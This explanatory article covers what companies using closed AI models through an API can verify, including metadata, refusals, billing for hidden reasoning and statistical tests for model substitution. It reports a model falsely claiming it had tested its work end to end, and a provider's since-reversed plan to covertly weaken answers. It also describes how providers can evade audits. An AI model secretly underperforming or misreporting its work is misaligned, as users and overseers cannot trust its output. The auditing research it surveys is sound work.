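# What companies can verify about a closed AI model they use only through its API

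## What a deployer can see and what it needs to know

Most organisations that build on large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, do not run the models themselves. They send text to another company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and pay for the output. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI services, notes that few organisations have the chips, data and engineering skill needed to run such a model. The provider is the company that owns or runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that builds a product or an internal process on it. A model is closed when the provider does not release its weights, the learned numbers that define the model.

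A deployer of a closed model can send requests and read responses. Many researchers call this input-output access "black-box access." The deployer pays a published price for a particular model and receives text with some usage figures. How much of this deal it can verify depends on which part is in doubt and what the provider will share.

Suppose a health insurer builds a claims assistant on such a model. For each claim, the assistant reads the medical notes and policy terms, then drafts a recommendation for a human handler to pay, refuse, or ask for more documents. The insurer sends one million requests a month. A fault that affects one in a thousand requests would affect a thousand every month, but any one handler would see only a few of them.

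### One request, there and back

The insurer's software starts the request by assembling a prompt. It contains a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every claim), the claim itself, passages from the policy, and descriptions of any tools (functions the model can call while it works). The insurer wrote or chose all of this and can log it in full. According to Anthropic's guide *Tool use with Claude*, the customer's application runs "client tools", such as a lookup in the insurer's policy database. "Server tools", such as web search, run on Anthropic's machines, and the customer sees only what they return.

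Many deployers reach the provider through a cloud platform, reseller or gateway, which can change the requests and responses that pass through it. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a response from the model Claude Fable 5 gives the model's name as "anthropic.claude-fable-5", while Anthropic's own API gives "claude-fable-5". The sample response in Cloudflare's *Claude Fable 5* has an extra field for the gateway's metadata. OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models, translates each provider's reasoning settings into a common format. These changes are ordinary conveniences, but the insurer is still reading a record that another company could have altered. Zhou and colleagues point out that, without some additional mechanism, the customer cannot verify that a gateway's model comes from the provider the gateway names.

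The provider's gateway checks the insurer's credentials and usage limits. A separate safety classifier may also screen the request, and it can block or reroute what it flags. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic warns that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger the "bio" category, so a claim full of laboratory findings on a dangerous infection might conceivably do so. The insurer sees the verdict and the category, but the response has no field for a score or a threshold. When a request passes, the field for refusal details is empty.

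The insurer can also set up a fallback, so that a different model answers declined requests. Anthropic switches models automatically in its own apps, but API customers have to turn fallback on. The response then names the model that answered and marks the handoff. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model. This rerouting is disclosed, whereas in model substitution the provider or an intermediary secretly answers with a model or configuration other than the one named.

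When a request includes tools, Anthropic adds its own system prompt to the text the insurer sent. On Claude Opus 5.5, this prompt is 286 tokens long. Tokens, typically words or fragments of words, are the units in which a model reads and writes and in which providers bill. The guide gives the added prompt's length but not its wording. If all of the insurer's million monthly requests used tools, it would pay each month for 286 million tokens of instructions it did not write. The token count for the same prompt also varies by model. Anthropic's *Token counting* puts it roughly 30 percent higher on the Claude Fable models than on models before Claude Opus 4.7, because the newer models split text into tokens differently.

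The serving software then groups requests from several customers on shared chips and runs the incoming tokens through the model's weights layer by layer, producing intermediate values called activations. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to its decoding settings, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. All the possible answers to a prompt, with their probabilities, make up the model's output distribution for that prompt, and the insurer reads a single sample from it.

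On one borderline claim, for example, the model might give "pay" a probability of 0.90 as its next word and "refuse" 0.10, but the insurer sees only the word "pay". A log-probability is the logarithm of such a probability, here about −0.11 for "pay" and −2.30 for "refuse". (Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product of probabilities for a long answer into a sum.) If the provider then quantizes the model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save money, the probabilities might shift to 0.86 and 0.14. The insurer could notice this change from a handful of requests if it had log-probabilities, but it would have to repeat the same request hundreds of times if it had only the text. OpenAI's API reference lists log-probabilities as an optional extra.

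Many current models also generate hidden reasoning text while working out an answer. The provider bills for this text but withholds it or returns only a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning, but the customer can request a summary, which a different model writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the same arrangement, in which customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see.

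Finally, each response reports the input and output tokens that the deployer is billed for, and the output count includes reasoning tokens. In a worked example on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a request uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, so the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens. If all the insurer's requests were like this, it would pay for about 3.3 billion output tokens a month and be able to read 300 million of them. Anthropic also charges for a request that it declines as "bio" before producing any output, but not for one that it declines as "cyber".

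### Levels of access

There are several levels of access between the insurer's and full access to the model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an auditor with black-box access to someone who may crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component. Access to log-probabilities falls between these two levels, since anyone who has the weights can also compute the log-probabilities.

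Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define a finer scale of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access covers querying the model and examining its output. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, some view of the activations, the safety classifiers' responses, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full activations, the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights, and the ability to inspect the classifiers themselves. Even black-box access can include things the insurer does not get, such as the model's raw reasoning or the model with its classifiers switched off. An ordinary API customer therefore has slightly less than black-box access, plus an occasional grey-box item such as log-probabilities.

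Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access. Documents about training data or training procedure are compatible with many different finished models, whereas a query produces evidence about the system under test. This argument is persuasive when the auditor knows which system it is querying, but the insurer does not quite know. Its queries produce evidence about the system that responded at that moment, which may be neither the model it was billed for nor the one that will respond tomorrow.

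### What the insurer would like to check

The provider states some of the following claims outright, and the insurer merely assumes others:

- The model that answered is the one the insurer asked for.
- It ran in the agreed configuration, with the expected precision, decoding settings and added instructions.
- It has not changed since the insurer tested it. Change under an unchanged name is called drift.
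- The bill matches the work done, including the work the insurer cannot read.
- The provider and any intermediary handle patients' data as promised. Anthropic, for instance, marks individual API features as eligible for zero data retention or for use under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, but no field in a response can show that a server kept no copy.
- The model behaves safely in this use. It does not invent policy exclusions, for example, or treat similar patients differently.
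- It contains no backdoor, meaning built-in behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

An answer to any of these questions can be weak or strong. The least demanding kind only detects a discrepancy, where one observation contradicts another or contradicts a promise. In July 2026, a customer posting as Ben_B reported such a case in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A request for a single chess move, with output capped at 128,000 tokens, had produced a four-character answer and a charge for 466,818 output tokens. The same response listed 21,064 reasoning tokens. Those figures cannot all be right, and the customer could see this from stored responses alone. OpenAI's support staff escalated the report. But the logs could not provide an independent count, so the customer's estimate of a roughly ninefold overcharge assumes that OpenAI's own reasoning figure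 is correct.

Estimating a rate takes more evidence. If the insurer checks 3,000 randomly chosen requests for invented exclusions and finds none, it can put the true rate below about one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, because at that rate a sample of 3,000 would contain none only about 5 percent of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). There could still be up to about a thousand bad drafts a month. The estimate holds only for requests like those in the sample, answered by the same system.

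Proving a claim means ruling out every alternative. Sampling cannot prove, for example, that the named model answered all of the million requests. Proof requires evidence that ties each answer to a particular computation, and the computation happens on the provider's machines.

Convention partly determines who has to supply the evidence. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They liken the null hypothesis, the test's starting assumption, to a legal presumption, which must be disproved by whoever challenges it. If the presumption is that the named model answered, the insurer has to show otherwise, and its failure to find contrary evidence doesn't confirm that the named model answered. If the presumption is reversed, the provider has to show that the named model did answer.

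### Service integrity

For the claims about the model and the bill there is a precise definition. Zhou and colleagues say that a service has integrity on a workload $\mathcal{X}$ when, for every request $x$ in it,

$$D\big(S(x),\, M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S, x) = \pi\big(\tau_S(x)\big).$$

$M^*$ is the model the customer contracted for, and $S$ is the system that serves the requests. $M^*(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the promised and served output distributions for request $x$ under the published decoding settings, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for the slightly different numbers that the same model gives on different chips or in different batches. In the billing condition, $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service actually consumed on the request, $\pi$ is the published price function, and $c(S, x)$ is the amount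 billed.

The contract has to define $D$. One candidate is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. On the borderline claim, the probabilities of the two one-word answers shifted from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.86 and 0.14, a distance of 0.04. The quantized model would pass with a tolerance of 0.05 but fail with a tolerance of 0.01.

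The definition covers every request in the workload, so a test on selected prompts can reveal a breach but cannot establish compliance. The distributions are over the complete generated sequence, including hidden reasoning, so the insurer never receives everything it would need to compare. A provider breaks the first condition if it pads the reasoning with unnecessary tokens, even if it counts them honestly, and breaks the second if it miscounts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect either breach.

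It is also narrower than the insurer's list. If the contract names a product that the provider can update at will, drift may not be a breach. A model with a backdoor meets both conditions if the provider serves it faithfully and bills for it correctly. The survey treats user data privacy and model behavior as separate security goals.

Zhou and colleagues searched four scholarly databases for work up to June 2026 to see where research effort has gone. Screening reduced 2,316 records to 91, and citation-chasing and targeted searches added 29. Of these 120 studies, 52 are attacks, 18 are measurements or benchmarks, and 50 are defenses. The survey classifies each study by the layer of the service it concerns, the adversary it assumes, the goal at stake, and whether its tests included a production service. For defenses, it also records the type of guarantee (cryptographic or statistical, for example),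 whether the evaluation used attackers who adapt to the defense, and whether it ran on a model with at least 7 billion parameters. Finally, it records whether a customer can deploy the defense without the provider's cooperation, which is possible for 20 of the 50. One author classified all the studies, and a second independently classified 30. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and was lowest on adaptive evaluation and deployability.

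Only 7 of the 120 studies address service integrity, while 53 examine whether models follow their behavioral rules. The real gap is probably larger, because the survey tried to collect every study on service integrity but included only a representative selection of the behavioral work.

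## What the API traffic reveals

The insurer can start with the metadata it already receives with each response. These fields are separate from the answer's text and show which model answered, why it stopped, whether a classifier intervened and how many tokens each attempt used.

### One response, field by field

Anthropic documents a sample response to a request that Claude Fable 5 declined and Claude Opus 4.8 then answered. These are its main fields:

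| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | `claude-opus-4-8` | The model that produced the returned answer |
| `content`, first block | Fallback from `claude-fable-5` to `claude-opus-4-8`, trigger "cyber" | The point where one model took over from another, and why |
| `stop_reason` | `end_turn` | The model finished its answer |
| `stop_details` | null | Details of a refusal, if the response is one |
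| `usage` | 412 tokens in, 264 out | The attempt that produced the answer |
| `usage.iterations` | Fable 5: 535 in, 0 out. Opus 4.8: 412 in, 264 out | Every attempt, including declined ones |

Several of these fields are easy to log wrongly. The main `usage` figures leave out declined attempts, so the full record of what Anthropic will bill is in `usage.iterations`. When a classifier interrupts a model halfway through an answer, the insurer never receives the interrupted text if it waits for complete responses, but Anthropic still bills for it. If the insurer streams responses, receiving the text piece by piece, the opening event contains the name of the model the insurer requested. Only the later fallback block and the final usage figures show that a different model finished the answer.

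The fallback model's use can be harder to spot on later turns in the same conversation. When Anthropic routes those turns straight to the fallback model, the response has no fallback block, because no model declined on that turn. The insurer has to check the name in `model` and the entry type in `usage.iterations`.

Besides "cyber" and "bio", a refusal's category can be "frontier_llm" (help with developing competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (asking the model to write out its hidden reasoning) or "general_harms" (other policy areas). According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A scanned laboratory report could therefore cause a refusal even if the handler's question was harmless.

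The API returns a refusal with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so monitoring software that looks for error codes misses it, and the insurer could lose some of its drafts without any alarm. Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every fallback answer, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. Unnoticed refusals can also distort evaluations. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a failed one.

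How often Fable 5 requests fall back to another model depends heavily on the task. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that 20.9 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, triggered a refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score of 84.3 percent on that benchmark therefore reflects the work of both models. Without the fallback fields, a deployer running the same test would attribute the whole score to Fable 5.

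### OpenAI's and Google's fields

OpenAI reports some policy blocks as errors, with codes that include "bio_policy" and "misalignment_policy_violation", according to its *Get a model response*. The misalignment code comes from a system that monitors agents (models that act through tools) for actions their users may not have intended, such as transferring or destroying data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the API returns HTTP status 403 if this system blocks a request before the answer starts to stream. An alarm based on error rates would detect such a block, but it would miss Anthropic's refusals because they aren't returned as errors.

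The absence of such an error means different things depending on which API and features the request uses. OpenAI's monitor can stop a conversation only if the request uses the Responses API and one of three features that carry context from call to call. On other Responses API requests, it can alert deployers who have set up alerts. It doesn't cover the Chat Completions API.

Some of OpenAI's fields disclose changes that no field in Anthropic's sample covers. In OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, `service_tier` gives the processing mode actually used, which may differ from the one requested, and `input_transformations` lists earlier reasoning that OpenAI withheld from the model. Other interventions may show up only in the timing. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may hold back a streamed response while it runs extra checks on a user it suspects of breaking its policies. If the checks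 pass, the answer arrives late, which would look like a busy server in the insurer's logs.

Google gives the model's name in a field called `modelVersion`. According to the *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*, Google's documentation for one of its app-building libraries, the value is "unknown-model-version" when Google's servers do not specify one. Google discloses more about filtering than Anthropic does. Its *GenerateContentResponse* includes safety ratings for each candidate answer and feedback on the prompt.

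All three companies report token counts. The sample in Google's *Gemini Interactions API* lists 7 input tokens, 20 output tokens, 22 "thought" tokens and a total of 49. The total is correct, but that doesn't show that the individual counts are accurate, because 122 thought tokens and a total of 149 would also add up.

### Tool calls and the deployer's own records

A deployer can also keep records independently of the provider, the most useful of which are records of tool calls. When the claims assistant needs a policy limit, the model returns the name of a function and its arguments. The insurer's software runs the function and sends back the result. OpenAI's API gives each call an identifier that links it to its result, so the insurer can reconstruct the whole exchange. Because the lookup ran on its own machines, the insurer knows first-hand which call the model made and what result it received.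 For a tool that the provider runs, such as web search, the insurer has only the provider's list of queries and pages opened.

Suppose a draft recommends refusing a physiotherapy claim because the policy covers only twelve sessions. If the log shows that the database returned a limit of twenty, the draft is wrong. If no limit appears in the prompt or in any tool result, the model had no source for the figure, even if it wrote that it had checked. Anthropic's system card lists similar faults in Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. In one example, the model wrote that it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security issue. A log of the commands the model executed would expose both faults.

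A deployer that records calls at this point can also stop them. OpenAI advises customers to deny unauthorized actions, hold high-risk changes for human approval and keep audit logs. Deployers still need the logs when a provider does its own monitoring. OpenAI's misalignment monitor runs alongside the conversation, so an agent may already have acted by the time the monitor stops it. The stopped chat cannot resume. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* recommends reviewing the work the agent has already done, but a deployer with no record of the tool calls would have little to review.

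The insurer can roughly check for added text by estimating the number of tokens in its stored prompts and comparing that with the input token count reported with each response. When a request uses tools, Anthropic adds a system prompt, which should explain a gap of a few hundred tokens. A larger gap that appears only in traffic through one gateway could mean that the gateway is adding its own instructions.

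Data retention is one of several questions on its list that the insurer cannot answer from these records. A quantized model returns the same fields as the full-precision one. A normal response gives no sign of a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared. A single claim cannot show that similar patients are treated unequally, although comparing thousands of claims may.

The provider or an intermediary writes the metadata fields, including those that bear directly on a question. The `model` field is text that a server fills in, and a company that secretly used a cheaper model could easily put the expensive model's name there. Zhou and colleagues describe the interface as the customer's only way to see what the provider served and how much it charged. The metadata can therefore show whether the provider's statements are consistent with each other and with the deployer's own records, but not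 whether they are true. The statements are still some evidence, because a false model name would be a written misstatement to a paying customer, repeated on every affected request. But a provider can weaken a service without making any field false.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic planned to do this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model's system card, a document on its safety and capabilities, described several safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). These would openly pass a request to Opus 4.8. A further safeguard covered frontier AI development, including work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine learning chips. This safeguard would "not be visible to the user," according to the original passage quoted in *If Claude Fable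 stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but the software developer Simon Willison copied it at the time.

Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. The card named three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
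- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, so that a provider can alter a model's behavior without retraining all of it.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on the insurer was probably negligible. But if the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, these figures would mean that Anthropic was weakening around 30 percent of their requests. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be.

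Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers, whose systems might pose risks similar to its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to enforce the ban against those most willing to break it. It hid the restriction for practical reasons, which it explained in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

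The backlash began within hours of the release, according to Goldman's *Fortune* report, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Some critics objected mainly to the deception. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned AI." He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for cybersecurity and biology, and thought the policy was more about protecting the company's lead than about safety. Goldman also quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

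Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried, which would widen the imbalance of power.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, was less critical. It accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but called the secrecy a serious mistake, which the company fixed within 48 hours. That judgment of the secrecy seems right, at least from a deployer's point of view, because a customer that doesn't know about a restriction can't plan around it and may blame its own data or engineers for poor results.

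Anthropic reversed course the day after the release. It told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible classifiers. By June 11 it had revised the system card, and flagged requests were to fall back openly to Opus 4.8. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

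Under the original design, an affected API customer would have received a response with Fable 5's name, an ordinary stop reason, no refusal details and no fallback block. All of this would have been accurate, since Fable 5 did produce the answer. Prompt modification might have raised the input token count, if Anthropic included the added text in it. Steering vectors and fine-tuning act on the computation, so they would not have changed the count. The customer could only have noticed that the answers were worse than expected, and would have had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 for comparison.

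Under the revised design, the same request returns a refusal with the category "frontier_llm". If the customer has turned fallback on, the response instead contains a fallback block and another model's name. The customer can count these events, dispute the false positives, or move the work to another provider. Anthropic bills the customer for these refusals in the same way as for "bio" ones.

The public learned about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic described it in the system card. If Anthropic had omitted that passage, the API traffic would have looked the same. For the same reason, a response without a fallback block today shows only that Anthropic reported no fallback.

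### The bill for hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning creates a similar problem for far more customers. The insurer can roughly check the rest of its bill because it has the text it sent and the visible text it received, but it cannot count reasoning tokens it never sees. A summary of the reasoning doesn't help, because its length may not reflect the length of the original. OpenAI can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can send back on a later turn but cannot read.

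Overcounted reasoning tokens can add large sums to a bill. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, which Interconnects reported, the insurer's three billion reasoning tokens a month would cost $150,000, and overcounting them by 10 percent would add $15,000. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites an evaluation run with OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. More than 60 percent of that cost was for hidden reasoning, so a 30 percent misreport of those tokens could have cost over $12,000. Neither calculation is evidence that any provider has overcharged.

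The same paper proposes PALACE, a method that estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. A customer can use it without the provider's help. But the amount of reasoning can vary widely between two runs of a model on the same question, so these estimates are better suited to finding large, persistent discrepancies than to checking an individual charge.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct check, in which a trusted outside auditor examines only parts of the reasoning. The check is meant to catch both overstated token counts and real reasoning padded with filler.

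The check on quantity works as follows:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens.
2. It runs each token and each block through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The auditor chooses this model. A token's own embedding, joined to that of its block, serves as the token's fingerprint.
3. The provider applies a cryptographic hash function to every fingerprint. This produces a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all.
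4. It hashes these codes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single code remains. The structure is a Merkle tree, and the final code is its root. The provider gives the root to the auditor, which commits it to the full set of fingerprints.
5. The customer picks some tokens at random. The provider reveals their fingerprints and the neighboring codes needed to recompute the root, and the auditor checks that the result matches.

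For a response with 3,000 reasoning tokens, the tree would have 4,096 places (the next power of two), and each check would need only 12 neighboring codes. To claim 12,000 tokens, the provider would have to invent 9,000 filler tokens and fingerprint them before committing to the root.

A second check looks for such filler. Two small neural networks estimate whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. The auditor starts with 30 percent of the blocks and examines more if the scores are poor. If the response still fails after the auditor has examined every block, the auditor flags it, and the customer can ask the provider to justify the charge by disclosing the original reasoning.

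Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1, to which they added several kinds of filler. CoIn's average detection rate was highest, at 94.7 percent, when there were three fake tokens for every real one. When 10 percent of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1 percent of the inflated responses. Repeated audits could still expose a provider that padded every response this way, if honest responses failed the audit much less often.

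Genuine responses sometimes fail CoIn's checks because real reasoning contains dead ends. The network that compares blocks with the answer wrongly rejected 12.1 percent of genuine samples. After a false alarm, the provider must reveal the reasoning it wanted to protect. CoIn also doesn't address a model that reasons at unnecessary length. The extra tokens are real and relevant, and the customer still pays for them.

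The scheme depends on the provider to compute the fingerprints, build the tree and answer the auditor's requests, and the insurer cannot make the provider do any of this through the API. Sun and colleagues suggest that providers might adopt CoIn voluntarily, to show that they bill honestly while keeping their models' reasoning hidden. Across the wider field, Zhou and colleagues found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that customers could adopt on their own.

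## Testing which model is answering and whether it has changed

Customers can also check the model's answers, which doesn't require trusting the metadata. If a provider or gateway substitutes another model, or quantizes the named one, the output distribution usually shifts. A customer with enough answers can test for this shift by comparing them with answers from a reference model, which is a trusted copy or endpoint of the named model.

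### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the comparison as a statistical test on two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same decoding settings, to the reference model and to the API. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the API, the null hypothesis is

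$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the test and every answer } y.$$

The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level fixed beforehand, often 0.05. This level limits the rate of false alarms. The power of the test is its probability of detecting a real difference.

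Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')],$$

where the kernel $k$ is a measure of how similar two answers are. They found that a very simple one, the Hamming kernel, worked best:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

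The similarity measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, up to a maximum length $L$. If the two distributions are equal, answers from one source are, on average, as similar to answers from the other source as to each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. With several prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt, then averages the results across prompts.

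Suppose the insurer asks the reference model and the API three times each for a three-word recommendation on the same claim. The reference model returns "pay in full", "pay in full" and "pay in part". The API returns "pay in part", "ask for more" and "ask for more".

1. The three pairs of reference answers share 3, 2 and 2 words, an average of 7/3.
2. The three pairs of API answers share 0, 0 and 3 words, an average of 1.
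3. The nine pairs with one answer from each source share 7 words in total, an average of 7/9.

The estimated MMD is therefore $7/3 + 1 - 2 \times 7/9 = 16/9$, or about 1.78.

A permutation test shows whether 1.78 is unusually large. It pools the six answers, divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, and recomputes the MMD each time. If the null hypothesis is true, the original grouping is as arbitrary as any other. Four of the ten possible divisions give 1.78 and none gives more, so the p-value is 0.4 and the insurer has no real evidence of a difference. Even if the API had answered "ask for more" all three times, the p-value would have been 0.1, because the original grouping is always one of the ten. With four answers from each source there are 35 divisions, so the p-value could fall to about 0.03. Auditors with hundreds of answers use a random selection of divisions.

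The Hamming kernel compares how often each word appears at each position but ignores combinations of words, so it can miss some differences between models. The MMD would be zero between a model that answered "pay claim" half the time and "refuse appeal" the other half, and one that answered "pay appeal" and "refuse claim" equally often. Real models rarely differ only in their combinations of words. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantization and watermarking. It also detected almost every swap of one model for another. The hardest swaps to detect were within Meta's Llama family, where the test's power was about 75 percent.

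In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, all serving Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the reference model themselves. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from the reference model's at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together AI's passed them all. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.

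In the test, answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, so this result doesn't establish that Perplexity had swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, and an unannounced decoding setting could also have caused that.

### Partial substitution and evasion

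Asking the model what it is, or training a text classifier to recognise a model's style, is simpler than running a statistical test but much weaker. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that asking for a name does not distinguish sizes, versions or precisions of a model, and that classifiers fail to detect quantization. A dishonest gateway could also use a system prompt to tell a substitute model which name to give.

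Statistical tests are in trouble too if the provider substitutes only some requests. Suppose it sends a fraction $q$ of requests to a cheaper model with output distribution $R$. The customer then receives the mixture

$$Q = (1-q)\,P + q\,R.$$

The MMD is a squared distance between average features of the answers, so it shrinks with the square of the fraction $q$ of requests that go to the substitute model: $\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R)$. If the provider sends 10 percent of requests to the substitute, the MMD is 1 percent of what it would be under full substitution, and random variation between answers can easily hide it.

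Sample size limits every method. If the provider uses a substitute model for 1 percent of requests, chosen at random, an audit of 200 requests has a 13 percent chance of containing no substituted answer ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). For one request in a thousand, that chance is 82 percent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) criticises existing audits for fixing the number of queries by design, so the auditor cannot tell in advance whether it can detect a given rate of substitution within its budget.

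A provider can also try to recognise the test. The 2024 audit sent each prompt repeatedly, and one of its tasks was to continue 100-character fragments of Wikipedia. Hardly any paying customer does this. A provider that knew the method could send such prompts to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. Published prompts are even easier to recognise, because the provider can keep a list of them. Providers can also evade fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work called GhostPrint, which showed that fine-tuning can make a weaker model pass for a stronger one in fingerprinting audits.

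The insurer's best defense is to use its own claims as test prompts. If it picks them at random from real traffic, the provider has little basis for treating them differently from other requests.

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test to work with ordinary prompts, each sent to the API only once:

1. The auditor takes 100 natural prompts, such as real user conversations, and gets one answer to each from the API.
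2. It runs the reference model on its own machines and gets 100 answers to each prompt.
3. It scores every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each token stood, averaging the logarithms of those ranks.
4. For each prompt, it finds where the API's score falls among the 100 reference scores. An answer that scores higher than 83 of them has a rank of 0.83, and random draws break any ties.
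5. If the models are the same, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test of uniformity, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how uneven they are.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100 percent to allow for partial substitution. For a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test with the same number of API requests. Both tests flagged the 8-bit copy only about as often as they would raise a false alarm, with averages of 0.05 and 0.04. Hidden system prompts that removed the model's safety behavior were much easier to detect, and the rank test averaged at least 0.85 on all six combinations of model and prompt. It rarely flagged the same model running on a different type of chip.

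The two tests mostly agreed on live services. In one exception, the MMD test rejected a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank test rejected it in 19 percent of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

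Honest differences of this kind are a serious problem for audits. Hosts choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, TokenRhythm Technologies (2026) argues that auditors therefore have to test against a range of honest configurations. When the company recalibrated the MMD and rank tests to accept 16 to 19 such configurations, neither test had any measurable power with 200 requests to detect the main substitutes at a rate of 10 percent.

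API-TAIL, the company's own method, relies on the idea that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few odd ones. It gives each answer a score

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

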